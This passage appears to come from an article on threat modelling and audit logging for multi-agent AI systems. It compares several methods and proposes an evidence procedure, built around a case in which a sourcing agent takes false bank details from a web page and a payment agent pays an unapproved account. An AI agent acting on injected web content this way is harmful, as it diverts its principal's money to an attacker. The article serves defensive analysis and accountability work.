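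Schneider advises analysts to treat every agent as an unwelcome persona with "two faces", one that goes rogue and one that an outsider turns against its user. The sourcing agent fits the second. The advice helps with hijacked agents but not with a company that denies responsibility for an agent that worked as designed.

### What each method prompts for

The table grades the four analyses on the five kinds of evidence an auditor needs. "By itself" means an analyst who follows the method literally would ask for the evidence. "With skill" means the method allows her to ask for it, but she has to think of the question. "Missed" means she would have to go outside the method to find it.

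| Evidence | STRIDE per element | MAESTRO playbook | OWASP with T8 | Attack tree of the theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | By itself | By itself | By itself | With skill |
| In what context | With skill | With skill | By itself | With skill |
| Whether it complied with policy | With skill | With skill | By itself | With skill |
| Who was responsible | By itself for Ines, missed for the firm and the vendor | By itself for Ines and the firm, with skill for the vendor | With skill | Missed |
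| Whether the record is trustworthy | By itself | By itself | By itself | Missed |

These grades are one reading of one case, and another analyst could reasonably disagree. OWASP does well on context and policy because T8 mentions opaque decisions and unverifiable compliance. It gets only "with skill" for responsibility because T8 doesn't require the log to name Ines. MAESTRO would do worse with Huang's original lists, and the attack tree would do better with the vendor's denial as its goal. Because the example is about missing evidence, the grader also knows in advance what is missing, unlike a team working before launch.

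### How practitioners combine methods

Bishop Fox uses STRIDE to model the wider system around an agent and MAESTRO to examine the agent more closely. Combining the two for its flight-booking agent mainly adds actors and trust boundaries. One actor is a legitimate employee who makes honest mistakes, such as entering a date in a format that the agent reads differently. Another is an airline's system that moves costs from the ticket price into fees, so that an expensive flight looks like the cheapest. Including the honest employee helps with accountability because it gives the analyst a dispute that involves no attack.

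Bishop Fox also reports that some organisations begin by treating their own agents as insider threats. Ines's firm would then have a good reason to give each agent a separate account, as it would any employee who handles money. But the comparison could mislead an investigation, since an agent doesn't have an insider's motives and can't be made to repay anything.

*Beyond the Mandate*, by researchers at Ben-Gurion University and the financial software company Intuit, takes the opposite approach. It treats agents as surfaces that an attacker can use, and attributes intent only to people and organisations. It makes repudiation one of six attacker goals and includes a user who dishonestly denies having consented. It also counts damage to receipts and other evidence as a loss of integrity, so such damage has a severity score above zero, unlike the missing approval field at Dana's shop.

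The team applied MAESTRO, AIVSS and STRIDE together in detail, but to a testbed rather than a system in daily use. Their list of actors puts everyone who develops or operates the software in one category. That category would include both the firm and the vendor, so an analyst who copied the list might overlook a dispute between them.

Schneider works through scenarios, attack trees and OWASP tags, then checks MAESTRO's seven layers for gaps. He bases this method on his own architecture reviews, where he found that applying STRIDE component by component gave incomplete results, though he gives no figures. His example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft Copilot. Each component could pass a STRIDE review while the attack moved through all of them. He argues that applying STRIDE to the whole attack path would reveal the problem.

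That suggestion also applies to evidence. An analyst who follows the bank details from the web page to the payment, and asks at each handover whether both sides could later show what they exchanged, will find most of the missing records. By contrast, Zambare and colleagues adopted MAESTRO for their network monitor because they judged that they could not trace a threat through memory, planning and tools with STRIDE, PASTA or OWASP.

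The *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* combines elements of other methods. It begins with business context, as PASTA does, continues with trust boundaries, and then applies OWASP's threats layer by layer. A team that completes it will have asked many of the right questions about evidence, but in different phases and possibly with different people present.

### A procedure that starts from the dispute

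The firm could gather those questions into one short exercise and run it alongside whichever method it uses to find attacks. The following seven steps are a proposal, which the example illustrates but does not test:

1. List the actions that move money, change important data or commit the organisation to something. Include changes to the agents themselves.
2. Name a person who owns each action.
3. Write down the question that a dispute about the action would raise.
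4. List the fields needed to answer it.
5. Decide which program records those fields and who keeps a copy.
6. Check what the record would reveal about people.
7. Stage a failure and ask someone who didn't build the system to investigate it.

For the laptop purchase, the first four steps might produce this table.

| Action | Owner | Question in a dispute | Fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines starts a purchase | Her head of department | What did she ask for? | Login, time, full request |
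| The planning agent delegates | Head of purchasing | What did it tell the other agents? | Sender, recipient, full instruction, purchase number |
| The sourcing agent proposes a payee | Head of purchasing | Where did the bank details come from? | Page address, text that the model received, payee, account number |
| The payment agent pays | Finance director | Was the payee approved? | Account number, amount, version of the supplier list, result of the check, approval or "not required" |
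| Someone changes a setting or version | IT manager | Who set the agents up this way? | Old and new value, person, time, software and model versions |

The original log has none of the fields in the first three rows. For the payment, it has only the amount. The last row is the easiest to forget because the agents don't change settings, but the dispute between the firm and the vendor depends on that row.

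The supplier list needs a version number because it changes. If the firm removed a supplier in June, an auditor who checked a May payment against the current list would wrongly conclude that the agent had broken the rule.

Writing down the fields can also prevent the loss. When the finance director tests the form before launch, she sees "not run" as the result of the supplier check and can ask why.

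### Where to record the evidence

The recorder has to work while the agents run because, as Nian and colleagues point out, only a program present during the action can both observe it and protect the evidence.

*Verifiability-First Agents* (2025) describes a recorder of this kind, which produces a signed receipt for each action. The receipt records what the system executed, not what the agent claims to have done, and the system rejects actions that lack one. At the firm, a gateway could issue such receipts if it were the only component that held the bank credential. It would have to identify each agent separately, because even a validly signed receipt for procure-svc would not solve the original problem.

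The handovers are harder to record because they happen inside the vendor's software and may never reach the gateway. The firm could require the software, as a condition of purchase, to send instructions between agents through the gateway, or at least export them as they occur. If only the vendor held these messages, the firm would have to rely on the vendor for evidence in a dispute with it. The vendor would have the same objection to a log that only the firm controlled, so an outside auditor should receive regular fingerprints of the record.

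### The privacy check

Suppose Ines adds to her request that one laptop needs a larger screen because a colleague is returning from eye surgery. The firm needs her request as evidence of what she asked for, but the people who read payment logs don't need to know about the surgery. The *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* lists plain-text personal data in audit logs as an exposure to look for, and an analyst using LINDDUN would also notice the sentence about the surgery.

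The firm could remove the remark before storing the request, but if the planning agent bought the wrong model, the remark might explain why. It is better here to store the full request separately, with restricted access, and put only its fingerprint in the log. The firm can delete the request once nobody can dispute the payment any longer.

### The rehearsal

A week before launch, the firm puts up a test page with false bank details for an invented supplier and lets the agents make a purchase that sends one euro to an account the firm controls. The firm then gives the record of the purchase to an accountant from another department and asks her the five questions in the table.

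She answers four of them in an hour but gets stuck on where the false bank details came from. The gateway saved the whole web page, but the agent software shortens long pages before passing them to the model, and nobody recorded where it cut this one. She can't tell whether the model received the details from this page or from another. The field list correctly specified the text the model received, but the gateway saved the page before the software shortened it. The firm then routes the calls to the model through the gateway as well.

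A written review could easily have missed this, because "page text" appeared in both the requirements and the log. The firm should repeat the rehearsal when it adds an agent or a tool, or when the vendor changes how the software prepares the model's input.

### What the new record would settle

Now suppose the firm has made these changes to its record, but the supplier check is still off when the sourcing agent finds the page about Halden Direct.

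| Question | What the record proves | What people can still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| What did Ines ask for? | Someone with her login asked for 40 laptops from an approved supplier | Whether she should have checked the payee herself |
| Where did the bank details come from? | They appeared in the text from one page, and the sourcing agent passed them on unchanged | Who put them on the page, its owner or an intruder |
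| Was the payee approved? | The account was not on the list in force at 14:06, so the payment broke the rule | Whose job it was to enforce the rule |
| Who set the agents up this way? | The check was off at installation, and nobody changed it | Whether the vendor warned the firm clearly enough |

Ines benefits most. Before, she had only her word that she had asked for an approved supplier, and now the firm's own record supports her. Her login doesn't prove that she typed the request, but nobody in this dispute claims that someone else did.

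It is also fairly clear that the bank details came from the page, because the account number appears nowhere else in the sourcing agent's input. This is stronger evidence than the model's written reasoning would be, but it doesn't show whether the model followed an instruction or accepted a false statement. The difference matters to the vendor if it has promised in its contract to protect against prompt injection but not against false information.

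The firm and the vendor now agree that the vendor delivered the software with the check off and that the firm left it off. If the finance director saw "not run" during testing and did nothing, the record would help the vendor, even though the firm paid for the record. Who bears the 48,000 euros depends on the contract, the installation guide and perhaps a court, and the log can supply only the relevant dates and settings.
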